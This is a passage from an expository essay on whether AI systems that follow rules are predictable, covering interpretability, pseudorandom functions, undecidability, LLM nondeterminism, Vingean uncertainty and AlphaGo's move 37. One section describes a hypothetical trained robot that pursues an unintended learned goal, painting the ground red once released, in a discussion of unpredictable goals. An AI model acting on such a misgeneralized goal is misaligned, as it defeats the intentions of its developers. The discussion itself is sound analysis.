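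Cammarata's colleagues then asked whether understanding a neuron lets people predict when it will activate. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second AI system, given only a description, could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using the descriptions, AI systems also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is path prediction on a very small scale, since a person who reads the description can predict one of the steps the model will take to reach its output.

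Tigges and colleagues also found that the model needs only a small part of itself at any moment. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the neurons they studied, the model's error in predicting text rose by 2.9%. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same standard to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

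Describing each of those 286,000 neurons in one line would fill more than 6,000 pages for a single token. A person could understand every line and still not be able to work out what the model would print. So nearly all the parts can be rule-like without the whole being rule-based in the strict sense. Rule-like parts seem to be common in trained networks, but researchers had to look inside to learn which ones were there, because networks with different parts can be right equally often.

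## Does following rules make a system predictable?

Nanda and colleagues found a short rule inside a network that had learned clock addition, and that rule makes the network easy to predict. But other rules just as short, including one Turing had running in 1950, produce behaviour that people can't foresee.

Turing defied anyone to predict the replies of a program on the Manchester computer, which answered each sixteen-figure number within two seconds. He thought that even a thousand years of observation would not be enough to learn to predict them. At one question every two seconds, observers would get about 16 billion replies in that time, covering fewer than one in 500,000 of the sixteen-figure numbers.

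The observers would have plenty of information, though. If Turing's 1,000 units of storage were binary digits, he could have written at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs. A single sixteen-figure reply can rule out all but about one in 10¹⁶ of them, so some twenty replies might be enough to identify the right one. But the obvious way to use those replies is to try every possible program, which no computer could do. Turing didn't prove that there was no easier way, and a modern codebreaker might find one.

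### Rules that hide themselves

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali opened *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986) by quoting Turing's challenge, then worked out how to set one that nobody could meet. Their solution, now called a pseudorandom function, is a family of rules. A secret key, which is a string of random binary digits, determines which rule is used. Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, define it by two properties. Anyone who has the key can quickly calculate the reply to any input. Without the key, nobody can tell the replies from random numbers in any practical amount of time, even if they choose each input after seeing the earlier replies.

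Goldreich and colleagues described the second property as an exam. The candidate asks for as many replies as they have time for, then chooses a new input. The examiner shows them the true reply and a random number, in random order, and asks which is which. The candidate can do hardly any better than tossing a coin, so they can't work out the true reply or even recognize it when they see it.

The construction needs only a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into one twice as long that still passes every fast test for randomness. Suppose the input is 101. The procedure goes like this:

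1. Put the key through the generator and cut the result into a left half and a right half. The first digit of the input is 1, so keep the right half.
2. Put that half through the generator and cut the result again. The next digit is 0, so keep the left half.
3. Do the same once more. The last digit is 1, so keep the right half, which is the reply.

An input of 128 bits takes 128 rounds. A table of truly random outputs for all such inputs would need about 4 × 10⁴⁰ bits, but the key has only 128. If the generator is simple, this procedure is a rule in the strict sense, because a person could state it in a paragraph and carry it out with a pencil.

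Bogdanov and Rosen explain that a clever observer can't learn to predict the replies because a successful predictor would also be a test for randomness. Someone could train it on replies from an unknown source and then check whether it predicted the next one. If it usually did, the source must be the function, because nobody can predict random numbers. But then the replies would be distinguishable from random ones, which contradicts the definition. Here too the observer has enough information, since the number of replies needed to learn the function in principle grows only in proportion to the length of the key, but the observer has no fast enough way to use them.

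All this assumes that one-way functions exist, which is unproved. One-way functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, as multiplying two 300-digit primes appears to be. Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. Both can exist only if P ≠ NP, because otherwise a fast search could find a key that fitted the replies. People can also be wrong about particular candidates. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, but they named no algorithms, and their statement isn't evidence that pseudorandom functions in general fail.

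These functions can be used to authenticate messages. Alice and Bob share a key. Alice ends each message with a tag, which is the function's output for that message, and Bob recalculates the tag to make sure the message came from her. He can check ten thousand tags and find every one correct, but an eavesdropper who has seen the same messages and tags still can't forge a tag for a new message. The tags are reliable, checkable and produced by a short rule, as the observer's argument requires, yet the eavesdropper can't predict them.

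### When everyone knows the rule

Someone defending step 6, the inference from rules to predictability, could fairly object that the eavesdropper doesn't know the whole rule, because the key is secret. Bob knows the whole rule and can predict every tag. But a rule's output can be hard to predict even when no part of the rule is secret.

Consider a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, it gives 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which is 10 steps. Starting from 28, it gives 14, 7, 22, 11, 34, 17, 52 and 26, then follows the same path, for a total of 18 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The numbers 28, 29 and 30 all take 18 steps, but 31 takes 106.

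Lothar Collatz asked in 1937 whether every starting number eventually leads to 1. Computers have tried every number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹, and all of them do, so the outcome is easy to predict for any number a person is likely to pick. ACM Ubiquity's *The Collatz Mystery* describes the general question as unsolved. To find out how many steps a number takes to reach 1, people generally have to follow the steps.

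Turing thought that philosophers and mathematicians were particularly likely to assume that as soon as a mind has a fact, it has all the consequences of that fact. He said that machines often surprised him because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry and made mistakes.

To predict what a rule-based process will do, a person needs to know the rule and have the computing power to apply it, unless a shortcut makes most of the work unnecessary. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time does 999 additions. Someone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can get the total, 500,500, with one multiplication and one division. The halving-and-tripling rule has shortcuts for some starting numbers, such as 1,024, which is ten 2s multiplied together and so reaches 1 after 10 halvings. Nobody knows a comparable formula for 27, but anyone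 can count its 111 steps by hand in a few minutes.

The developers of a language model know its rule in the loosest sense, because they have its weights and code. But they can apply the rule only with machines like the ones that run the model. If a model uses a trillion weights for each token, it does about two trillion multiplications and additions per token. A person doing one a second would need more than 60,000 years to work out the next token. Turing noted that one computer could predict another from its table of states if it was fast enough. But he estimated that the Manchester machine had about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, so nobody could have written the table out.

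### What the theorems rule out

Mathematicians may yet find a shortcut for counting the steps from 27, but for programs in general, some kinds of prediction are provably impossible. The best-known example is the halting problem, which goes back to Turing's work of 1936. The problem is to determine, for any given program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If it does stop, running it is enough to find that out, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

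Suppose someone had written a predictor, a program that always answered this question correctly. A programmer could use it as part of another program, the contrarian, which works like this:

1. Take the text of any program as input.
2. Use the predictor to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own text.
3. If the prediction is that it would stop, loop for ever. If the prediction is that it would not, stop.

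When the contrarian runs on its own text, it loops forever if the predictor predicts that it will stop, and stops if the predictor predicts that it will loop forever. The predictor is wrong either way, even though it has the program's complete text and unlimited time to examine it, so no such predictor exists.

In 1972 the mathematician John Conway proved the same limit for rules similar to the halving-and-tripling rule. No program can decide, for every such rule and every starting number, whether the sequence reaches 1. His proof does not settle the question for the original rule.

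Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from stopping to every property of a program's input–output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as adding correctly. Given any program and input, a programmer can write a new program that runs the old one on that input, ignores its output, and then adds two numbers the user has typed. The new program adds correctly if the old one stops, and otherwise never reaches the addition. A perfect test for correct addition would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The theorem doesn't apply to facts about a program's text, such as its length, or to whether a program stops within a thousand steps, which anyone can find out by running it for that many steps.

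Both theorems depend on programs that may run for ever. A language model normally has a limit on the length of its replies, so people can find out what it will print by running it. The time hierarchy theorem is closer to this situation because it applies to programs that stop. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems if they have substantially more time. For example, they can solve some problems in about n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, but not in about n² steps. The proof uses another contrarian program, but one with a time limit.

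No general method can quickly predict what every program will do. Suppose people want to know whether a program will print "yes" within 2ⁿ steps, where n is the combined length of the program and its input. They can find out by running it for that many steps. But any method that gives the right answer for every program must sometimes take more than n¹⁰⁰ steps on long inputs, and the same is true for any other fixed power of n.

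The physicist Stephen Wolfram makes a broader and less exact claim, which he calls computational irreducibility. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he argues that predicting a system without following its steps would take a more sophisticated computation than the system's own. He holds that no such computation exists, because people and any AI they build are at most as sophisticated as the system. For many systems, then, the only way to find out what happens is to go through all the steps.

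Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a simple rule. In rule 30, which he found in 1981, the colour of each new cell depends on the three cells above it. The new cell is black if the left-hand cell is black and the other two are white, or if the left-hand cell is white and at least one of the others is black. Much of the pattern that rule 30 produces from a single black cell looks random, although Wolfram had expected simple rules to produce simple behaviour.

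Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts. He trained one with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, then gave it the first half of new patterns and had it continue them. It was usually right where the pattern was simple. In the complicated parts it was often roughly right but wrong about the details, and once it had made a small mistake, the rest got worse. This is weak evidence for irreducibility, because a bigger network might have found regularities that this one missed. Wolfram noted that the network's error had sometimes dropped suddenly during training, and he could not rule out another drop.

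Unlike the time hierarchy theorem, Wolfram's principle has not been proved, and there is no agreed way to measure how sophisticated a computation is. Wolfram also accepts that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects of its behaviour that people can work out with little computation. Under the halving-and-tripling rule, for example, any number of the form 4a + 1 becomes 3a + 1 after three steps, so 25 becomes 19. The behaviour people want to predict may well lie in one of these pockets, so knowing that a system is irreducible doesn't tell them whether they can predict that behaviour.

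### Programs that people can predict

The theorems concern methods that have to work for every program, but particular programs can be very easy to predict. A program that starts with a whole number, keeps subtracting 1 and stops at 0 will certainly stop, because the number can't keep getting smaller for ever. The halving-and-tripling program is hardly any longer, but its numbers go up as well as down, so the same argument doesn't work. Lean normally requires an argument like the countdown one before people can use a repeating procedure in a proof.

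Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program adds correctly. Two of the checkers that accepted the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Their developers didn't need a method for judging all programs, because they could design each checker with its correctness proof in mind and change any part that made that proof too difficult.

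ACM Ubiquity raises the question of whether the Collatz question is computable. In the technical sense it is, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Undecidability applies only to infinite collections of questions. A particular language model has a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many prompts and, in principle, a complete list of the replies it gives when it always picks the top-scoring token. None of these theorems rules out such a list, though it would be far too long to write down.

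This is a good reply to anyone who thinks computer science has shown rule-based systems to be unpredictable. It doesn't justify step 6, though, because that step requires predictability to follow from being rule-based, and the program that counts down and the function that tags Alice's messages are both rule-based. Whether people can predict a system depends on which rule it follows and what they want to know about it. Engineers often choose designs whose behaviour they can work out in advance. Training normally adjusts a model's weights to improve its answers and doesn't reward making the process easy to predict, so even if a model has learned a rule, there is no particular reason to expect one that makes its behaviour easy to predict.

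### Does a language model give the same answer twice?

A system is repeatable if the same input always gives the same output, which is a weaker requirement than predictability. Language models usually aren't repeatable, because they choose tokens partly at random. But at a temperature of zero, the program always takes the top-scoring token, so identical requests should get identical replies.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different replies. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

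Someone who predicted the most common complete reply every time would have been right only 78 times in 1,000. If that reply was one of the 992, they would still have been right about the 103rd token at least 99% of the time. A person checking the birthplace would have marked all 1,000 replies correct, because Queens is part of New York City.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits for each value in these calculations. A machine that kept three significant figures would add 1,230 and 23.4 and get 1,250, not 1,253.4. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

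Thinking Machines found that the order varied mainly because a server processes requests from many users together, in batches, and the software divides up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. Many people had assumed that the order varied because chips do many calculations at once and some happen to finish before others. But when the researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models, they got exactly the same result each time.

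These differences are usually too small to matter. A token that leads by 4 points, as the correct one did in the invented example of Turing's sum, will almost certainly stay ahead. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher. The program then adds a different token to the text, and everything after it may be different too.

The researchers rewrote the routines so that they add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With these routines, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The new routines are slower. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the new routines and 42 after an improvement. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, a widely used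 program for running language models, had adopted the approach.

According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the GPUs can also significantly change a model's replies. The problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering, where a rounding difference in the first few tokens can lead to a different chain of reasoning and affect how many answers are correct.

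Turing thought digital machines were safe from a similar problem. He wrote that in the physical world, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later, but that reasonably accurate knowledge of a digital machine's state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of its state many steps later. He was thinking of small physical imperfections that don't change the machine's state, such as a wheel that stops slightly out of place but still counts as being in the same position. A rounding difference does change the state, and two states that start out almost the same can lead to very different text. The server is still deterministic, since the same set of requests would produce the same replies, but a user can't see what everyone else is asking.

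If the arithmetic doesn't depend on other users, someone with the weights can find out how a model will respond to a prompt by running a copy first. A company could use this to read a reply before the model sends it to a customer. This replicates the response rather than predicting it in advance, because the copy has to go through the same steps as the original. The copy might finish first on a faster computer, but it would still need exactly the same input, so it couldn't produce the reply before the customer had typed the question or, if the model is going to read tomorrow's news, before that news was available.

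## What can be predicted about a system known only to be reliable?

Running a copy of a model requires its weights, and the observer with the pocket calculator has only a record of ten thousand sums without a mistake. That record is enough to predict the model's answers to more sums, because the observer can work out the next answer and be almost sure that the model will print it.

How sure the observer can be depends on the length of the record. A model that got one sum in 3,333 wrong would have only about a 5% chance of getting through ten thousand randomly chosen sums without a mistake. So after seeing ten thousand correct answers, the observer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.03%, provided that the next sum comes from the same range as the others.

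The same reasoning lets us predict much less when a task has many right answers, such as writing a program to sort a list of names. If the program has 100 places where either of two choices would work, such as two names for a variable or two orders for a pair of lines, then there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, working programs. The model's reliability is a reason to expect one of them, but it doesn't help us predict which one.

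### How much uncertainty reliability leaves

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among eight equally likely options has three, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the option. For options with probabilities p, the uncertainty, or entropy, is −Σ p log₂ p. With n options, it is at most log₂ n, and reaches that only when they are all equally likely.

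Suppose that a system has an error rate of ε on some task, that V is the set of valid outputs and that W is the set of invalid ones. For someone who can tell which outputs are valid, the entropy H of the next output is limited:

H ≤ h(ε) + (1 − ε) log₂|V| + ε log₂|W|

Here |V| and |W| are the numbers of outputs in the two sets, and h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the entropy of an event that happens with probability ε.

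The formula comes from splitting the prediction into two questions, whether the output will be valid and which output it will be. The first has an entropy of h(ε). The second takes at most log₂|V| more bits to answer if the output is valid, which happens with probability 1 − ε, and at most log₂|W| more bits if it is invalid.

For example, a model might add pairs of eight-digit numbers and get 1% of the sums wrong. Each sum lies between 20,000,000 and 199,999,998, so someone who knew only that range would have up to 27.4 bits of uncertainty about the model's answer. For someone who can add, V contains a single number, so the middle term is 0 because log₂ 1 is 0. The first term is about 0.08 bits. If the wrong answers also lie in the possible range, the last term is at most 0.01 × 27.4, or about 0.27 bits. The total is at most about 0.36 bits. Over a thousand sums, the person who can add could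 learn all the model's answers from about 360 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, instead of about 27,000.

The model that always writes a working sorting program has an error rate of 0, so only the middle term remains, which is log₂ 2¹⁰⁰ = 100 bits. A perfect record can therefore leave hundreds of times more uncertainty about the output than a record with 1% errors.

The 100 bits are a maximum. The model might write exactly the same program every time, in which case there would be no uncertainty. Someone who read a few hundred of its earlier programs might notice this, or notice that it always gives the variables the same names. But they would learn this from the content of the programs, which a list of ticks and crosses does not include.

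The result also depends on how many different wrong answers are possible. If the adding model's wrong answers could be any text of 125 characters, at eight bits a character, the limit would rise from 0.36 bits to about 10. The observer would still predict the exact output 99 times in 100. Almost all the uncertainty would come from the remaining errors, and a record of successes gives no information about those.

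Low entropy doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict the output, either. Suppose a flawless system receives the product of two 300-digit primes and has to print the smaller one. There is one valid output, so the formula gives 0 bits. Yet people who don't already know the primes can't predict what the system will print, although they could check it instantly. As with pseudorandom functions, they have all the information they need but can't do the calculation. The observer can predict the output only if the task has one right answer and the observer can find it.

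### Who will win, and how?

Chess is useful for studying what an observer can still predict when they can't find the right answer. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge faced a similar difficulty when he tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story. An author would have to be as clever as the character to work out what the character would do.

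Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work about AI and mathematics, applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers wanted it to play better than they did, so they had to give up predicting its exact moves in their heads.

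Arbital states two limits on the principle. It applies to predictors who have no machine to help them, and only to games too complicated for anyone to play perfectly. Noughts and crosses falls outside it, because a careful child can play it perfectly. If the child has two marks in a line and the opponent can't win at once, the child knows the opponent will block the third square, however clever the opponent is.

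In a complicated enough game, a person can be uncertain about the moves but confident about the result, a state of mind known as Vingean uncertainty. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the chess program Stockfish 17 as an example. People who play against it can't predict its moves, but they can easily predict that it will win. The better a program plays, the harder its moves are to predict and the easier the result.

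A person can predict the result of a chess game without being able to predict the moves, even though the moves determine the result. Suppose a beginner is about to play Stockfish, which has the white pieces. White has 20 possible first moves, and the beginner, having no idea which one Stockfish will choose, gives each a 5% chance. The beginner would do the same for an opponent who picked moves by rolling a 20-sided die, so the entropy of the first move is about 4.3 bits in both cases. If the beginner is just as unsure about later moves, the forecasts of the two opponents' moves will match throughout the game. But the beginner expects to lose to Stockfish and has a good chance of beating the opponent who rolls the die.

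A person who could see every consequence of every chess move could work out the chance of each result from the chances of the moves, but nobody can see that far. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that a surprising move from a stronger player suggests that the position has some feature the weaker player has missed. A surprising move chosen by rolling a die is probably a blunder. The beginner therefore bases the forecast of the result on a belief about how the opponent chooses moves, rather than on a forecast of the moves themselves.

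Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences) describes what such a belief has to contain. A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. At each junction, the visitor doesn't know which way the car will go, but is confident that it will reach the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and had to take a completely different route. This confidence depends on believing that the friend wants to get to the airport, can plan a route and knows the streets.

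A record of success doesn't establish all of that. If an accident closes the main road, the visitor expects the friend to find another way. The networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on Manhattan taxi journeys also had a nearly perfect record, but they coped badly with closed streets. Someone who knew only the record had no reason to expect this. So there are two kinds of outcome prediction. One extends a track record to similar cases and needs no assumption about goals. The other relies on a system's ability to steer towards a goal and can cover cases unlike any in the record.

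In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether people can make the second kind of prediction about trained systems. They ask how anyone knows what goal such a system has. The prediction seems easy for AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, since one need only know that each move will bring it closer to winning. But if "goal" is just a summary of what a system tends to do, one has to predict its behaviour to know its goal. If the goal is something the system acquired in training, it may not be the one its developers intended. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze. Released into the world with a pot of red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to prefer red floors.

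Before its release, the robot's record of finding red squares would have matched that of a robot with the intended goal. People would have been right to predict that it would solve the next maze. Their mistake would have been to assume that the result it reliably produced was its goal, and to predict from that what it would do with paint. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing a goal engineers had built in would solve the problem, but they don't expect anyone to be able to build one into the most capable systems.

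### A proof that smarter systems are unpredictable

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to turn Vinge's difficulty into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict what a smarter-than-human system will do to reach its goals, even if they know the goals. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
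2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof shows only that a person will fail to predict some of a superintelligence's decisions. Step 3 follows only if the person can predict all the decisions, or at least all the ones that make the superintelligence superior. A chess player might foresee 39 of Stockfish's 40 moves and lose because of the other one. Yampolskiy accepts that predictions can be better than random and claims only that there is a limit to how good they can get.

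Weaker players can predict many of a stronger player's moves. AlphaGo's developers trained one of its networks on about 30 million positions from games between strong players. In 2016 they reported that it correctly predicted 57% of such players' moves in games it had not seen. On its own, that network played worse than the people whose moves it was predicting.

Step 3 also assumes that the person makes the predictions by thought alone. Someone who read Stockfish's next move from a second computer running the same program would predict it perfectly and be no better at chess. A commenter on Arbital's page raised a harder case, in which a person does all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who examined one a second would need more than six years to match one second of its work, but would predict the move correctly. By step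 3, that person is as smart as Deep Blue, at least at chess. Most people would instead compare them to Turing's clerk, who follows a book of rules without needing to understand their purpose. Step 3 fails in this case if speed counts as part of intelligence, and if speed doesn't count, the machine was never smarter than the person.

For many tasks, a predictor doesn't need to match the system's general intelligence. A ten-year-old can predict that a superintelligence whose goal is to give the right answer to 34957 + 70764 will print 105721. The proof doesn't rule out the observer predicting the system's sums with a calculator, because matching the system at addition is enough.

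People can also predict some properties of decisions that they can't predict exactly. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky notes that a beginner can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Yampolskiy collects other examples from the literature. Chemists know enough about molecules to be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to exclude some possible futures. Archaeologists of the far future who dug up an alien machine might recognize superconducting cables as a good way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Such predictions are more trustworthy when people understand the subject well. Chemistry is a much safer case than human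 psychology, where people keep discovering new ways to influence each other.

A system's large-scale behaviour may also be predictable. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, the rows of cells that Wolfram studied. They found that some systems whose details can be worked out only step by step behave predictably on a large scale, and they built simpler automata that reproduce that behaviour.

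Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a system surprises its predictor in proportion to the difference in their intelligence. This can't be right in general, because nobody can predict the roll of a 20-sided die, and strong players often fail to foresee a beginner's blunders. Unpredictability is therefore poor evidence that a system is intelligent. Similarly, we can't infer much about whether a system is predictable from being able to check its answers.

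Yampolskiy concludes from the proof that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe. But a guarantee of safety would be about properties of the system's decisions, such as that none will cause a disaster, and the proof doesn't settle whether people can predict those properties. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a related result, which uses the halting problem to show that no single method can decide for every program whether it is safe. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the same limit applies to deciding which programs work as calculators, and that it has hardly held back the development of reliable calculators.

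They still think the behaviour of highly intelligent systems may be impossible to predict, for another reason. An intelligent system can't be certain what it will decide until it has weighed the reasons. If a simple method could predict whether its decisions would be safe, the system could apply that method to itself and know the result before weighing anything. They therefore argue that no such method can exist.

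The first premise is plausible for exact decisions, but the argument also needs it to hold for properties of decisions. Diners may not know what they will order until they have thought about it, yet they can be sure before opening the menu that they won't order anything inedible. If a system can have similar knowledge about itself, a simple method might predict that its decisions will stay within certain limits without predicting the decisions themselves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that a highly intelligent system might find a reason to cross limits that seemed obvious beforehand. That is a fair worry, but whether it applies depends on the particular system and limits, and the logic of deliberation doesn't settle it.

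### What makes an output surprising?

Whether an output is surprising depends partly on what the observer expected. Turing used this point in 1950 when replying to Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. He considered the claim that a machine can "never do anything really new", and asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from seeds a teacher had planted. He preferred to address the claim that machines never surprise us, because he could answer directly that they often surprised him.

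Turing expected critics to say that such surprises came from a creative act in his own mind and were no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Turing replaced Lovelace's claim about originating things with one about surprise, which she never mentioned. A rainbow can surprise people without anyone having tried to be original, and a friend's original theorem may not surprise anyone who knows how clever the friend is. In a 1951 BBC broadcast, Turing went further and said he would be inclined to credit a machine with originating something if its program led it to do something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated. Delacroix points out that people don't normally use "originate" that way. A mother may be unable to predict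 what her toddler will do next, for example, but still not think it original.

Delacroix calls Turing's surprises trivial because they come only from people's limited ability to store and process data. Non-trivial surprises make people question how they understand themselves or the world. Some come from another person's attempt to be original. For Delacroix, this involves interpreting shared expectations to challenge them while still being understood. A pupil who has mastered long division can work independently, but being able to question and change the rules is a different kind of independence.

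This is a convincing objection to Turing's account of originality, but it matters less for prediction. Turing calculated hurriedly, so he could not predict what the machine would print, and he would have been no more able to if the result had changed his view of the world.

Mathematicians have two measures of surprise that roughly match Delacroix's distinction. Shannon's measure, sometimes called surprisal, is −log₂ p for an event that the observer had given a probability of p. The entropy in the formula above is the average surprisal. Bayesian surprise measures how much an event changes the observer's beliefs, and one common version is

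Σ p(after) log₂ [p(after) / p(before)]

where the sum runs over the hypotheses that the observer is considering. If a fair lottery draws the number 4071 out of 10,000 possible numbers, the surprisal is 13.3 bits. But the Bayesian surprise is zero for anyone who was already certain that the lottery was fair, because they have learned nothing about how it works. Delacroix thinks that such measures are useful for designing machines that learn but leave out much of what surprise means to people.

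### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, one that suggested moves and one that estimated who would win from a position. Its developers had trained it on games between people, then had it play thousands of games against versions of itself.

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game startled professional players. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, told Google Arts & Culture that the move went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced human player would have made it. AlphaGo won the game. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities until this move convinced him that it was creative.

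The move is famous for having had a probability of 1 in 10,000. A 2016 statement from Google makes clear that this was AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a human player was to choose the move, not how likely AlphaGo was to choose it. Someone with a copy of the program and enough computing power might have predicted the move. For an observer who expected AlphaGo to play like a person, the surprisal was 13.3 bits, the same as for the lottery number.

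A Go board has 361 points, so after 36 moves about 325 are still empty. A player choosing among them at random would have played move 37 about once in 325 tries. By AlphaGo's estimate, human players were about 30 times less likely than that to play it. They had learned through training to avoid the move, so they were less able to predict it than someone who knew nothing about the game.

Unlike the lottery number, the move also changed what experts believed. Suppose a professional had thought there was a 10% chance that moves of this kind could be good, and raised it to 80% after studying the game. The Bayesian surprise would be 0.8 × log₂ 8 + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.9), or about 2 bits. A spectator who didn't know the conventional teaching would have had no such belief to revise. Delacroix suggests that if members of the public were surprised, it was because a machine had surprised the experts.

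In Delacroix's terms, the move was "generative" but not original. The rules allowed it, and it was the experts who recognized that it undermined their assumptions about strategy. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, nevertheless called it a "single creative play" in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). Delacroix and Hassabis disagree about what creativity requires, but both accounts are compatible with the fact that the experts failed to foresee the move, though everyone knew what AlphaGo's moves were for.

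Knowing the purpose of AlphaGo's moves didn't make the result certain. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, and Google wrote that this surprised everyone, including its own staff. Lee won the fourth game after playing move 78, to which AlphaGo also gave a probability of 1 in 10,000. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes this move as just as unlikely and inventive as move 37. To predict that a system will reach its goal, one has to know how good it is compared with the obstacles it faces. AlphaGo's record before the match was a poor guide to that, because Lee was much stronger than Fan Hui.

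### Could anyone have listed it in advance?

Nobody predicted move 37, but anyone could have included it in a list of possible moves. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, base an argument about novelty on this difference between predicting an outcome and knowing the range of possible outcomes. They call something "unprestatable" if it arises from a process whose range of possibilities can't even be predicted. The roll of a die is unpredictable but not unprestatable, because people can state in advance that it will be a number from 1 to 6.

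Their main example of the unprestatable is the evolution of life. Kauffman and Roli's *Biology, not physics, holds the key to reality* argues that organisms constantly find new uses for things, in ways nobody could foresee even in principle. Kauffman has often used the example of the swim bladder, the air-filled sac that keeps many fish afloat and that he traces to the lungs of earlier fish. A scientist listing everything those lungs did would not have included "keeping the fish level in the water", and once swim bladders existed, they made further things possible, such as parasites that live in them. Roli and colleagues think that some human art is like this too, but that AI systems are only "to some extent, unpredictable".

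*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar view of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Agents already produce valuable, novel and surprising results. But the paper argues that they fill gaps in an existing space of ideas and don't transform it, because they draw their actions from a model of human language.

In one sense, people can list everything a language model might write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible replies of 1,000 tokens. But that list also includes every text of the same length that a person could type. If being on such a list shows that a text isn't truly new, no poem or scientific paper is truly new either. If a text is unprestatable because nobody could list its ideas or the uses people might find for it, then something a model writes could be unprestatable too. Roli and colleagues need a reason for describing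 machines in terms of their possible outputs and people in terms of meanings. One candidate is that a living thing has needs of its own, which give it a reason to find new uses for things, but it is debatable whether a new idea has to start from a need.

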